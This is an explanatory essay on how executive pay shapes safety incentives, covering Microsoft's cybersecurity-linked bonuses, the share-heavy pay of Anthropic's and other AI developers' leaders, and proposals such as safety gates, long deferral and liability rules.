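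Options seem to have a different effect when ordinary workers hold them. *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* found lower injury rates at companies that gave options to their workforce. Its evidence includes a comparison around the time an accounting rule made companies count options as an expense. The researchers think options help companies keep experienced workers and encourage them to cooperate. Options might also discourage workers from reporting injuries, but only weakly, because a single report hardly affects the share price and, unlike with a group bonus, can't cancel the payment.

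The clearest evidence that short-term financial pressure affects injuries comes from research on earnings forecasts. Investors punish companies that miss analysts' forecasts, so managers who are close to the forecast have a strong reason to find a little more profit. Ozel and Caskey (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injury records from individual workplaces with their owners' earnings. Companies that just met or narrowly beat the forecast had more injuries than those that missed it or beat it comfortably. The difference was 10% to 15%, according to ISHN.

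Companies on either side of the forecast are otherwise fairly similar, so comparing them is more informative than comparing companies with and without safety pay. The companies that just met the forecast had also increased workloads and cut discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision. Underreporting is an unlikely explanation, because managers under pressure have no obvious reason to record more injuries than other managers.

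An increase of 10% to 15% would mean about three more injuries at the company that had 25, which might cost a chief executive the whole safety payment. But the executive in the earlier example would lose more than that payment if the share price fell 1%. If missing the forecast would lower the price by at least that much, the safety payment is too small to change the decision. Weakening the reward for short-term results, the other remedy in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, might have more effect.

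Ozel and Caskey found that the link between forecasts and injuries was weaker where unions were stronger, where workers' compensation premiums rose more sharply with claims, and at companies with more government business. Unions can insist on precautions, and government customers may require them. Premiums that rise with claims make each injury more expensive for the company, but they also give it a reason to discourage claims, so the link could look weaker there partly because some injuries weren't recorded.

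## Microsoft's link between executive pay and cybersecurity

In 2024, Microsoft began tying executives' pay to progress on a list of cybersecurity precautions. It did not set a target for the number of breaches, which can go unnoticed for months, whereas injuries are usually noticed the day they happen. The company wrote the list itself, and its own directors judge the results.

### Two intrusions and a promise

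In the summer of 2023, Chinese hackers broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. They stole 60,000 emails from the US State Department and got into the account of the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. In January 2024, Microsoft detected an attack on its own corporate email by Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state-sponsored group. The group also reached some of the company's source code and internal systems.

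The Cyber Safety Review Board, part of the US Department of Homeland Security, investigated the Chinese attack. In April 2024 it reported that the attack was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. According to CFO Dive, the Board recommended that Microsoft publish a reform plan with specific timelines and that its CEO hold senior officers accountable for carrying it out.

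Microsoft responded in May with *Security above all else*, in which its head of security, Charlie Bell, promised to base part of senior leaders' pay on progress in meeting the company's security plans and milestones. He did not say how much pay was at stake, and a spokesperson told CFO Dive to "stay tuned". Bell also listed dozens of goals for the Secure Future Initiative, a programme Microsoft had started the previous November, but gave no completion dates.

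Few large companies had done this before. The consultancy EY found that 12% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, considered cybersecurity or privacy when setting executive pay in 2023, up from none in 2018, according to HR Brew's *Why Microsoft is tying performance and compensation to cybersecurity efforts*.

### Nadella's smaller bonus for 2024

Microsoft's fiscal year ends on 30 June, so the promise came too late to change the bonus formula for fiscal 2024, which had no security category. Financial results determined 70% of chief executive Satya Nadella's bonus, and the directors' assessment of his "operational" performance determined the other 30%.

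The formula produced a high score in the year of the Board's report. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting* for 2024 puts the financial score at 138.08% of target and the operational score at 151.67%. Together they would have given Nadella $10.66 million. In their assessment, the directors credited him with reaffirming security as the company's top priority.

Nadella then asked the directors to reduce his bonus below the formula amount to reflect his personal accountability for security. They agreed and set it at $5.2 million, which was about $5.46 million, or 51%, less than the formula amount. Microsoft paid the full formula amounts to the other four executives whose pay it reports individually.

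Pringle (2024) notes in *Satya Nadella asked Microsoft to reduce his pay* that Nadella's total pay still rose from $48.5 million to about $79.1 million. Without the cut it would have been about $84.6 million, so he gave up 6.5%. The rise exaggerates how much more generous the directors had become, because they set his target share award at $50 million in both years. Accounting rules valued the shares at more than $71 million in 2024.

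The reduction was more than four times the largest penalty possible under the scheme that followed. If the new security category had already existed and Nadella had scored zero on it, with his other scores unchanged, his bonus would have fallen by about $1.2 million. The directors used their discretion to make the larger cut, but they did so at his request, and a chief executive who did not volunteer might have kept the whole $10.66 million.

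### What security was worth in 2025

For fiscal 2025, Microsoft made security a separate category in the annual cash bonus. To make room, it merged two categories covering products, strategy and customers. Revenue and profit kept their 70% weight, whereas Boeing briefly reduced the weight of financial results in bonuses for its commercial aircraft unit.

Microsoft published Nadella's score in each category for 2025. The last column below multiplies his $7.5 million target bonus by each weight and score.

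| Category | Weight | Score | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and operating income | 70% | 117% | $6.14 million |
| Security | 10% | 140% | $1.05 million |
| Products, customers and stakeholders | 10% | 160% | $1.20 million |
| Culture | 10% | 155% | $1.16 million |
| Whole bonus | 100% | 127.4% | $9.56 million |

The operational score was 151.67%, the same as in 2024, but this is a coincidence because the categories were different. The score is the average of the last three categories, so it is a poor measure of security. Security had the lowest score of the three, though still well above target. If the directors had rated it as highly as products and customers, Nadella would have earned another $150,000.

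Nadella's total reported pay for 2025 was $96.5 million, including shares valued at $84.2 million, according to Schütte's *Microsoft-Aktie dreht auf*. The security payment was 1.1% of that total. Even at the maximum score of 200%, it would have been only $1.5 million, or about 1.6%. The target payment for security was 1.25% of his $60 million target pay, less than the 2% in the earlier example of a typical large company.

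The share award matters far more, and no part of it depends on security. The number of shares Nadella earns depends first on four measures of revenue growth. Growth in Azure and other cloud services has a 35% weight, which makes it worth $17.5 million at target, 23 times as much as security. Microsoft then multiplies the result by between 0.75 and 1.5, depending on how its shareholder return compares with that of other large companies. If revenue growth is on target, the difference between the lowest and highest multiplier is worth $37.5 million at the original share price.

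This imbalance would matter less if security and cloud growth usually went together. Customers care about break-ins, and Microsoft sells security products to nearly 1.5 million of them, so a bad reputation could cost it revenue. But engineers who replace old login systems can't spend the same hours on new features, and customers notice a missing feature more easily than a weak login system. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that security will be neglected in that situation, and a bonus worth about 1% of pay corrects for this only slightly.

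Other senior leaders had somewhat more at stake. Operational performance counted for half of their bonuses, and security for a third of that half, or 16.67% of the total bonus. For Amy Hood, the finance chief, the security portion was worth about $417,000 at target, or 1.8% of her target pay.

Microsoft did not publish separate security scores for these executives. Hood, Judson Althoff and Brad Smith all received 156.67% for operational performance, and Takeshi Numoto received 140%, but outsiders can't tell whether security raised or lowered any of these figures. The five executives in the filing do not include Bell, who was running Microsoft's security organisation when he made the promise. Shareholders can therefore see how security affected the chief executive's pay, but not how it affected the pay of the person most directly responsible for security.

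### How the directors reached 140%

The compensation committee judges most of the executives, and the board's independent directors judge Nadella. The directors also consider his self-evaluation and the views of senior executives who report to him. Microsoft lists the kinds of factors both groups consider, such as reducing cyber risks, responding faster to attacks and building a "security mindset culture", but it does not publish a target for any of them.

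The explanation for Nadella's 140% mixes results with effort. It cites "quantifiable progress" on all six parts of the security programme but gives no figures for that progress. It also cites the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time on the programme, and credits Nadella with a new programme for sharing intelligence with European governments and help for more than 700 rural American hospitals. Those projects may be worthwhile, but helping a hospital protect its network does not make Microsoft's own network harder to break into.

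Microsoft's plan has no formula linking security results to pay, so it is what Michaely and colleagues call an implicit plan, the kind they found made no difference to measurable results. Microsoft could use a formula for many of its goals, since Bell's list contains numerical targets, such as protecting all user accounts with a login method that resists phishing.

### The reported total for 2026

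Multiplayer.it, an Italian gaming site, reports that Nadella's pay fell to $90.6 million in fiscal 2026 and that he missed his full bonus because of lower revenue from Xbox, Microsoft's video game business. Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* page lists that year's proxy statement, which comes ahead of a shareholder meeting on 8 December 2026.

Weak Xbox sales do not easily explain the lower total. Under the 2025 rules, Xbox had its own measure only in the share award, with a 15% weight. The reported total includes those shares at their value when the directors set the year's targets, before the results are known. If the rules stayed the same, weak Xbox sales would reduce the number of shares Nadella eventually receives, but would affect the reported total mainly through the company-wide revenue and profit measures in his cash bonus.

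Security can't explain most of the decrease either. Nadella's total pay fell by about $5.9 million, and he had earned $1.05 million for security the year before. If his target bonus and the weight given to security stayed the same, a security score of zero would account for less than a fifth of the decrease, and the most he could earn for security would be 1.7% of the $90.6 million.

### Security in every employee's review

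Microsoft also made security part of all employees' performance reviews from July 2024. Twice a year, employees discuss with their managers what they have contributed to security, and the company considers this in its annual decisions on bonuses and pay.

This differs from the group bonuses that discouraged injury reports at Edison. An engineer who reports a weakness does not automatically cost colleagues a payment, and can present the report as a contribution. An engineer who caused the weakness may still hesitate to report it, because the manager who hears about it also influences the engineer's pay. Staff whose jobs have little to do with security may also feel they have to find something to mention, which could produce a lot of minor activity.

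### Milestones or a count of breaches

The number of breaches would be a poor basis for a bonus. Serious breaches, like refinery explosions, are too rare for one year's count to show much about management, and the count also depends on how hard attackers try.

Companies also discover breaches late. HR Brew cites an IBM estimate that they take more than 200 days on average to detect and contain one. If every breach took 200 days and was equally likely to begin on any day of the year, about 55% would still be unresolved at the end of the year. Patrick Niemann of EY gave HR Brew the example of a company that rewards an executive for a year without incidents, then discovers that attackers had targeted it after all.

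The worst problem is that a count penalises companies for detecting more break-ins. Suppose hackers break into a company ten times a year and the company detects four. If better monitoring lets it detect eight the next year, the count doubles even though the company has become better at defending itself. Managers paid for a low count would have a reason to delay the new monitoring, or to classify a break-in as something less serious.

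Milestones avoid much of this. Managers can store security logs for two years or remove abandoned software whatever attackers do, and they lose nothing by disclosing a breach. In his May 2024 post, Bell reported that Microsoft had already removed 730,000 apps that were out of date or below its security standards. The new bonus can't have caused those removals, because they came before the security category existed.

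People can still improve a milestone figure without improving security. Many of Microsoft's goals require it to protect 100% of some group, such as its applications or user accounts, but the percentage covers only the ones it knows about. If a company protects 950 of 1,000 known accounts, it scores 95%. If someone then finds 200 forgotten accounts with no protection, the score drops to 79%. A bonus tied to this percentage discourages people from searching for forgotten accounts, which may be the ones an attacker would use. Microsoft's plan includes a complete inventory of its systems, and rewarding additions to that inventory would reduce the problem.

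A list of milestones also leaves things out. In July 2025, just after fiscal 2025 ended, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers that customers ran themselves. An earlier patch had not fully fixed the flaws. The victims included US government agencies, and Microsoft linked some of the attackers to the Chinese state. Bell's specific goal for fixing serious flaws faster covered cloud services, so Microsoft could have met it without fixing software on customers' own servers any faster.

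The SharePoint attack shows the limits of an annual score. The 140% that Microsoft published in October 2025 covered the year to June, so the directors did not have to take the attack into account, even though the flawed software dated from before then. The attack does not prove that the programme failed, because Microsoft is a constant target and nobody can count the attacks that its new precautions prevented.

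Independent checks would make the milestones more reliable. Security managers and engineering teams report progress to the senior leaders every week, and the board reviews it every quarter. The directors therefore rely heavily on information from people whose pay depends on the result. They could hire outside testers to try to break in without warning, and base part of the score on how often the testers succeed and how quickly staff notice. The Cyber Safety Review Board provided a similar independent check when it examined a real attack, and its conclusions were much harsher than the scores the directors gave that year.

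The directors could also make pay depend on security for longer. Microsoft's clawback policy lets them recover bonuses and shares after an accounting restatement, or if an executive committed, knew of or deliberately ignored a significant legal or compliance violation. A breach caused by ordinary neglect might not meet either condition. Nadella's share awards take three years to vest, which is long enough for many hidden intrusions to be discovered. A malus term covering serious security failures would let the directors cancel some of those shares before they vest. With three awards outstanding at a time, the term would apply to about $150 million of shares at target.

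## What AI developers' executive pay rewards now

Microsoft bases about 1% of its chief executive's pay on security. Other companies that train the most capable AI models have so far disclosed pay terms that mostly reward executives for staying in the job and raising the company's value. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has disclosed a lot about its executives' pay because it had to describe it in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public in November.

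### Dario Amodei's pay at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received $17.96 million for 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives the parts:

| Part of pay | Amount |
|---|---|
| Salary | $654,167 |
| Restricted stock units, which turn into shares when they vest | $9.26 million |
| Options to buy shares at $2.38 each | $4.03 million |
| Personal security | $2.75 million |
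| Proceeds of a share buyback | $1.15 million |
| Private flights, pension contribution and a valuation report | $0.11 million |

These parts add up to the total, so there is no annual bonus. Anthropic would have to create one before it could copy BP or Microsoft. Otherwise, it would have to attach a safety condition to the shares.

Amodei's options vested monthly during 2025. One twelfth of his stock units vests each quarter from February 2026, provided he stays at Anthropic and its stock market registration takes effect. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* describes the registration as the performance condition on the 2026 awards too. Anthropic has now met that condition, so Amodei only has to stay. The company told investors that it pays mainly in shares to keep its leaders and align their incentives with long-term shareholder value.

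The reported amounts understate how much the awards can pay. The filing lists Amodei's 2025 units and options at $13.3 million. At $97, the closing price on the first day of trading, they would be worth about $260 million. The units and options he received in 2026 would be worth almost $400 million at that price, if they all vest.

Neither Financial Express nor NDTV Profit mentions a safety measure. Anthropic may still have one, since a newspaper summary can leave out a minor term. But both describe the vesting conditions in some detail, so they would probably have mentioned a safety condition on the main share awards.

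Anthropic has a clawback policy that, according to Financial Express, lets it recover pay after a financial restatement. The mandatory US clawback rule does not cover Amodei's awards because they depend on time and the listing, not on a financial measure. Unless Anthropic's policy is broader than that rule, the company could not use it to recover those awards after a restatement or a serious safety failure.

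### What a 10% change in value is worth

Amodei's yearly pay is small compared with the value of the shares he already owns. A second article in Financial Express puts his holding at about 237.3 million shares after the offering, including some options and stock units. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) gives the offering price as $83 a share. The table compares a 10% change in the value of his stake with his current salary of $1.38 million.

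| Basis of the estimate | Value of stake | 10% change | Equivalent in years of salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| All his shares at $97 | $23.0 billion | $2.3 billion | 1,670 |
| All his shares at $83 | $19.7 billion | $2.0 billion | 1,430 |
| Forbes' estimate | $14.1 billion | $1.4 billion | 1,020 |
| One fifth of his shares at $97, if he gives away the rest | $4.6 billion | $460 million | 330 |

International Business Times' *Anthropic Prices Record $81.3 Billion IPO at $83 a Share* reports the Forbes estimate and puts the stake at about 1.3% of the company. But that share of the $1.5 trillion offering value is $19.5 billion, close to the figure from the share count, so Forbes may have applied some discount.

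By any of these estimates, an ordinary safety bonus would hardly matter. If Anthropic paid Amodei $1 million for a safe year, he would gain as much from a share price rise of less than half a cent, or about two cents if he kept only a fifth of his shares.

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, is not a founder, but he also has far more at stake in shares than in salary. He joined in 2024 and holds about 9.5 million shares and options. A 10% fall in the share price from $97 would cost him about $92 million, or 74 years of his $1.25 million salary. Anthropic forbids its executives to hedge their shares, for example by buying protection against a fall in the price, so they can't easily reduce this exposure without selling.

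An accident that halved the share price would cost Amodei $11.5 billion, far more than the malus terms in the earlier cases could take. Lawsuits can be expensive too. Meta, another AI developer, agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If Anthropic had to pay that much, a 1.3% owner would bear about $234 million.

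Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose an AI system could cause $10 trillion of damage and bankrupt a developer worth $1.5 trillion. A precaution that lowered the chance of this by one in 10,000 would save the world $1 billion on average, but shareholders only $150 million. If the precaution cost $500 million, it would be a bad investment for shareholders even though the world would benefit by twice its cost. Paying executives in shares therefore gives them the weakest incentive, relative to the harm, to prevent the largest disasters.

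Going public may also add short-term pressure. Analysts will probably forecast Anthropic's earnings, and Ozel and Caskey linked workplace injuries to pressure to meet such forecasts. That is only indirect evidence about how an AI developer would respond.

### What SpaceX, Alphabet and OpenAI disclose

SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, paid Elon Musk $54,080 as chief executive in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025*. It has also promised him shares with extra voting rights if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts 1 million people on Mars. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that SpaceX went public in June at $1.77 trillion, so its value would have to more than quadruple from that level to reach the target.

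| Measure | Amodei's awards at Anthropic | Musk's award at SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Time served | Units from 2025 vest over three years | None reported |
| Share price or company value | No target reported, but a higher price makes the awards worth more | Market value of $7.5 trillion |
| Revenue | None reported | None reported |
| Other milestones | Stock market registration, now complete | 1 million people on Mars |
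| Safety | None reported | None reported |

Revenue still affects both men's wealth, because investors pay more for a growing company. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.58 billion in 2025, and reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026.

The Mars condition is in effect a gate, so SpaceX has made a very large share award depend on a non-financial goal, though one unrelated to the safety of xAI's models.

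Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, had reported pay of $10.9 million for 2025, of which $8.8 million was for his security. Alphabet also reports "compensation actually paid", which includes changes in the value of shares he has not yet received. By that measure, his pay was $213.9 million, nearly 20 times as much. The larger figure is a better guide to his incentives because it reflects how much he gains when the share price rises.

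OpenAI gave the SEC a confidential draft prospectus in May 2026, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, and must make it public at least 15 days before it begins presenting the offering to investors. Until then, outsiders can't check whether the draft describes any safety condition on chief executive Sam Altman's pay.

Altman's other investments could also influence his decisions. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expects the filing to bring closer scrutiny of potential conflicts between Altman's portfolio and OpenAI's business. A chief executive who owns part of a supplier can gain from a large contract with it, and a safety measure in the pay plan would not remove that incentive.

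In September, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, citing safety concerns about increasingly capable AI systems. In June, the company had given a more general reason for waiting, saying that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* suggested a commercial motive as well, because Anthropic's growth looked stronger.

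OpenAI is private, so it doesn't face the pressure of a daily share price, but its shareholders still profit from growth. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in March and $1.25 trillion in November. Employees can also profit without a stock market listing, since Altman announced that they could sell shares at $687.69 each.

### The trustees' fixed fees

One group of Anthropic's overseers, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, does not profit when the company grows. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. Its rules forbid trustees to own shares in Anthropic or receive pay that depends on the company's profits or actions. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, receives $425,000 a year in cash and the other trustees receive $400,000 each, according to another Financial Express article.

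Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports fixed pay for work that is essential but hard to measure. A trustee loses no money by backing a costly delay but earns nothing extra for improving safety, so the trust depends on choosing people who care about safety and understand it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

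The directors the trust elects can own shares. From 2027, Anthropic will pay outside directors $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock units. The chair of the compensation committee, Vas Narasimhan, will receive another $30,000 in cash. A 10% fall in the share price would cost a director $32,500 on one year's award, so directors have much less reason than the founders to put the share price first.

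The founders also limit the trust's power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which do not include electing the trust's directors. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

### Public benefit status and the founders' votes

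Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and lower its share price.

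This status makes it easier for directors to defend delaying a profitable model, but it does not change what the delay would cost the executives. If the shares fell by 10%, Amodei would lose $2.3 billion, just as he would at an ordinary company.

The founders' 50.1% vote similarly makes it hard for outside investors to force a change of policy after a costly precaution. But each founder has one vote on how to use this power, according to Financial Express, and each holds roughly 240 million shares. A 10% fall in the share price from $97 would cost each of them about $2.3 billion. Unlike the trust's members, the founders therefore have their own money at stake when they decide.

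When Anthropic listed, Amodei also publicly promised that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and said it "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making a weaker commitment, in which Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Breaking the promise might hurt Amodei's reputation, but no reported term of his pay depends on keeping it.

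### Giving shares away and leaving before they vest

Anthropic's prospectus says the founders have pledged to give most of their shares to charity, according to The News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei pulled in $18 Million last Year*. An AI-generated summary in The Straits Times puts the figure at 80%. If Amodei cares only about the money he keeps, a pledge of that size reduces his reward for a higher share price by four fifths, though a 10% change in the price would still be worth 330 years of his salary.

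The pledge makes less difference if Amodei also cares about what his donations could achieve. He would still have a reason to raise the share price, because a higher price would let him do more good. Giving shares away also does not necessarily mean giving up votes. Amodei can vote 4.6 million shares held by donor-advised funds, which are accounts for charitable giving.

Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, to find out whether they care more about money than its mission, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). This is a weak test, because a candidate gives up nothing by giving the answer the company wants.

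Resigning before shares vest is much better evidence that someone values other things more than money. If Amodei left after four of the twelve instalments of his 2025 units had vested, he would normally forfeit units worth about $111 million at $97 a share. That is only about 0.5% of his stake, but an employee without a founder's holding could lose most of their wealth by leaving early.

Severance agreements signed in October 2026 reduce this cost for Amodei, Rao and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. If the company dismisses them without cause, or they resign for "good reason", they get an extra 12 months of vesting on their time-based awards. This could help an executive dismissed for opposing a launch, but it would help one who resigned in protest only if the dispute met the contract's definition of good reason.

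A resignation can warn the public or embarrass the company, but it doesn't change how anyone else is paid. If the people most worried about safety are the first to leave, those who remain may be less willing to delay a model.

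## Proposals to tie AI executives' pay to safety

Few people have explicitly proposed tying AI executives' pay to safety. The most specific proposal, a shareholder resolution at Meta, only asked the board to study the idea, and dealt with children's safety rather than the catastrophic risks of AI. Some writers instead propose changing how companies pay the staff who assess those risks, or making AI companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

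### The resolution at Meta

On 27 May 2026, Meta's shareholders voted on whether the compensation committee should report on the feasibility of tying senior executives' pay to child safety. Proxy Impact, which advises investors on shareholder votes, filed the resolution for Lisette Cooper, a finance executive. Thirteen religious and institutional investors with $800 million of Meta stock joined it, according to PR Newswire (2026).

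Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026) makes the case for tying Meta executives' pay to child safety. Two juries had found against Meta in March, one ordering it to pay $375 million, and more than 2,400 lawsuits were pending. Energy and mining companies tie bonuses to safety, but Meta had no weighted measure of child safety. Its 2025 bonus plan listed progress on "societal issues" among four priorities, yet its pay committee attributed that year's bonuses to revenue, user growth, wearable products and AI. Proxy Impact also cited a newspaper investigation that found Meta had loosened its chatbots' safeguards to increase use, despite staff objections.

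Meta's board answered that its pay programme already supported the company's priorities and that a report was unnecessary. The resolution received 3.4% of votes. *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter analysis, puts support at 11.1% without the shares of Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Those figures imply that he cast about 69% of the votes, so the resolution could not have received more than about 31% without his support.

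Zuckerberg's control doesn't explain why the other shareholders were so unenthusiastic about the pay proposal. Between 54% and 59% of independent votes had supported child safety proposals at Meta in each year from 2021 to 2024, according to Proxy Impact. Investors had been asking Meta to publish figures and targets, which they seem to have wanted more than a change in pay.

The resolution also couldn't have changed Zuckerberg's own incentives much, because he receives a $1 salary, no bonus and no share awards. Meta's other top executives have a target bonus of 200% of salary. If one of them had a $1 million salary and safety counted for 15% of the bonus, $300,000 would depend on safety. In March, Meta offered its senior executives share awards worth up to $900 million, which pay in full only if the company's market value reaches $9 trillion by 2031.

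Proxy Impact argues that Meta could choose measures from data it already collects, such as reports of child sexual abuse material and removals of underage accounts. But a count of reports could mislead. By Proxy Impact's own figures, Meta's reports of abuse material rose from 15.8 million in 2019 to 30.7 million in 2023, then fell by 6.9 million after the company began encrypting messages. Proxy Impact attributes the fall to encryption, which makes the material harder to detect. If that is right, a bonus for fewer reports would have rewarded executives for detecting less of the material.

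### Shareholders at the other large companies

Investors have made many proposals about AI at the other large technology companies, but few about pay. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, found that the number of AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reached double figures in 2026 for the first time. These proposals received 7.6% support on average, down from 21.4% in 2024. The subjects it describes include training data, emissions from data centres and board oversight of AI, but not executives' pay.

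A resolution at Alphabet, listed by ICCR (2026), a coalition of mostly religious investors, proposed a yearly vote on executive pay instead of one every three years. A yearly vote would let shareholders object sooner if executives received large bonuses after an accident, though the resolution was not about safety. Alphabet's founders control 52.9% of the votes, so they can defeat any such proposal. Anthropic's founders have similar power over most shareholder matters.

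US regulators may soon make it harder to get a proposal onto the ballot. In the 2026 season, SEC staff stopped reviewing companies' requests to exclude proposals. Amazon tried to exclude seven that season, and none went to a vote. A year earlier, when the staff still reviewed requests, four of the twelve proposals that Amazon tried to exclude reached the ballot.

Holloway (2026) reports in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* that the SEC is moving to end federal oversight of shareholder proposals. Without a federal rule, state law and each company's own rules would decide whether investors could put a safety-pay proposal to a vote. Microsoft has promised to preserve that right through 2027, but it already ties some executive pay to security. Investors would lose more at a company that does not tie pay to safety and has made no such promise.

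### What governments and companies have promised

California's and New York's laws on frontier AI require large developers to report serious incidents and to publish safety frameworks describing how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Neither law sets conditions on executives' pay, unlike California's law on electric utilities.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message as "police yourselves". None of the clauses in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord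 Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) concerns pay.

The accord could still help a board that wanted to tie executives' pay to safety. At BP, the safety committee advised the pay committee on deaths, and an AI developer's new oversight committee could advise its pay committee on incidents. The outside auditor could supply results that executives had not produced themselves.

Two weeks before the accord, the leaders of four AI developers publicly endorsed slower development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), an account of that day, mentions no promise by any of them to change their own pay.

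Some companies include AI goals in executives' bonuses, but these mostly encourage the use of AI, so an "AI measure" in a pay plan may have nothing to do with safety. According to Corporate Board Member's *The AI Compensation Challenge*, the goals fall within categories that usually account for 20% to 30% of the bonus, and most companies include them to signal that adopting AI matters.

### A scorecard measure or a gate

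In the simplest design, modeled on Microsoft's, the board would give safety a weight in the annual bonus and score executives on work such as finishing evaluations or fixing faults an auditor found. A company with an ordinary bonus plan could adopt this easily, but the sums would probably be small, like the roughly 1% of target pay that depends on security at Microsoft.

A gate could put far more money at risk, because executives would lose the year's bonus, share grant or both if the company broke its own safety framework, for example by releasing a model with a dangerous capability before the required safeguards were in place. Twelve companies have published such frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, so their boards wouldn't have to invent a standard.

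But a company can rewrite the safety standard that pay depends on. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* criticises a provision that let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached or neared a dangerous capability without them. Mark, a contributor to an online forum, notes that Anthropic has since abandoned its safety guarantee for new releases because it did not want to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. If executives' pay had depended on that guarantee, they could have avoided a penalty by changing the policy.

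A board could reduce this problem by using the framework as it stood at the start of the year and requiring the outside auditor to decide whether the company had broken it. The gate would still give executives a reason to write vague promises into it. A company with a strict framework could fail while a less careful competitor with a loose one passed.

Managers would also have a strong motive to find that a model fell just below a danger threshold, much as a manager near an injury limit has a motive to classify the next injury as a first-aid case. Suppose the framework requires extra safeguards once a model completes half of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model completes 51%. Rerunning the test with less time per task might lower the score to 48%. The threshold therefore works only if someone outside the bonus plan sets the test conditions beforehand.

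Even a gate on both the bonus and the share grant may put too little pay at risk. In the earlier worked example, the amount was $14.25 million. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, holds so many shares and options that a 1.6% rise in the share price from $97 would make up for that loss.

### Long deferral and the lesson from banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators concluded that banks had paid bonuses for profits that later turned into losses. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, called on large banks to defer about 40% to 60% of senior staff's bonuses for at least three years and to pay much of the bonus in shares. It also called on banks to cut deferred bonuses if the profits behind them disappeared. Britain later required its most senior bankers to wait seven years for part of their bonuses, then shortened the wait to four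 years in 2025. U.S. regulators proposed bonus rules in 2011 and 2016 but did not finish them.

An AI developer could hold back share awards for several years and cancel them if a serious safety failure came to light. An executive could then lose money over a flaw that hackers discover two years after a model's release.

*Regulating Bankers' Pay* (2010), by the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Holger Spamann, identifies a second fault in paying executives in shares, which deferral does not fix. Shareholders in a bank, like those in an AI developer, have limited liability, so they can lose no more than they invested. An executive paid in shares therefore gains from some gambles that are bad for the bank as a whole.

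Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and owes $95 to depositors and bondholders, which leaves $5 for shareholders. It can make a bet with an equal chance of gaining $10 or losing $15.

| Outcome | Change in the bank's assets | Change for shareholders | Change for depositors, bondholders or the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bet succeeds | +$10 | +$10 | None |
| The bet fails | −$15 | −$5 | −$10 |
| Average | −$2.50 | +$2.50 | −$5 |

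The bet destroys value on average, but shareholders like it because other people bear two thirds of the loss. Making executives wait seven years for their shares doesn't change this, because they still gain the full $10 if the bet succeeds and cannot lose more than the shares are worth if it fails. Bebchuk and Spamann suggested tying bankers' pay to a broader set of the bank's securities, including its bonds, so that executives would also bear some of creditors' losses.

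Paying executives partly in bonds works less well for AI, because much of the harm from a large accident would fall on the public, who hold no shares or bonds in the developer. The executives would have less to gain from a risky decision, but they could still lose no more than the value of their bonds.

Several writers would instead make the companies bear more of the loss. One proposal in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, would hold frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that the responsible company can't pay for. This would give every developer a reason to care how its competitors behave. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues for compulsory insurance because the competing companies mostly seem to be putting off dealing with catastrophic risk. Insurers could require precautions before covering a company.

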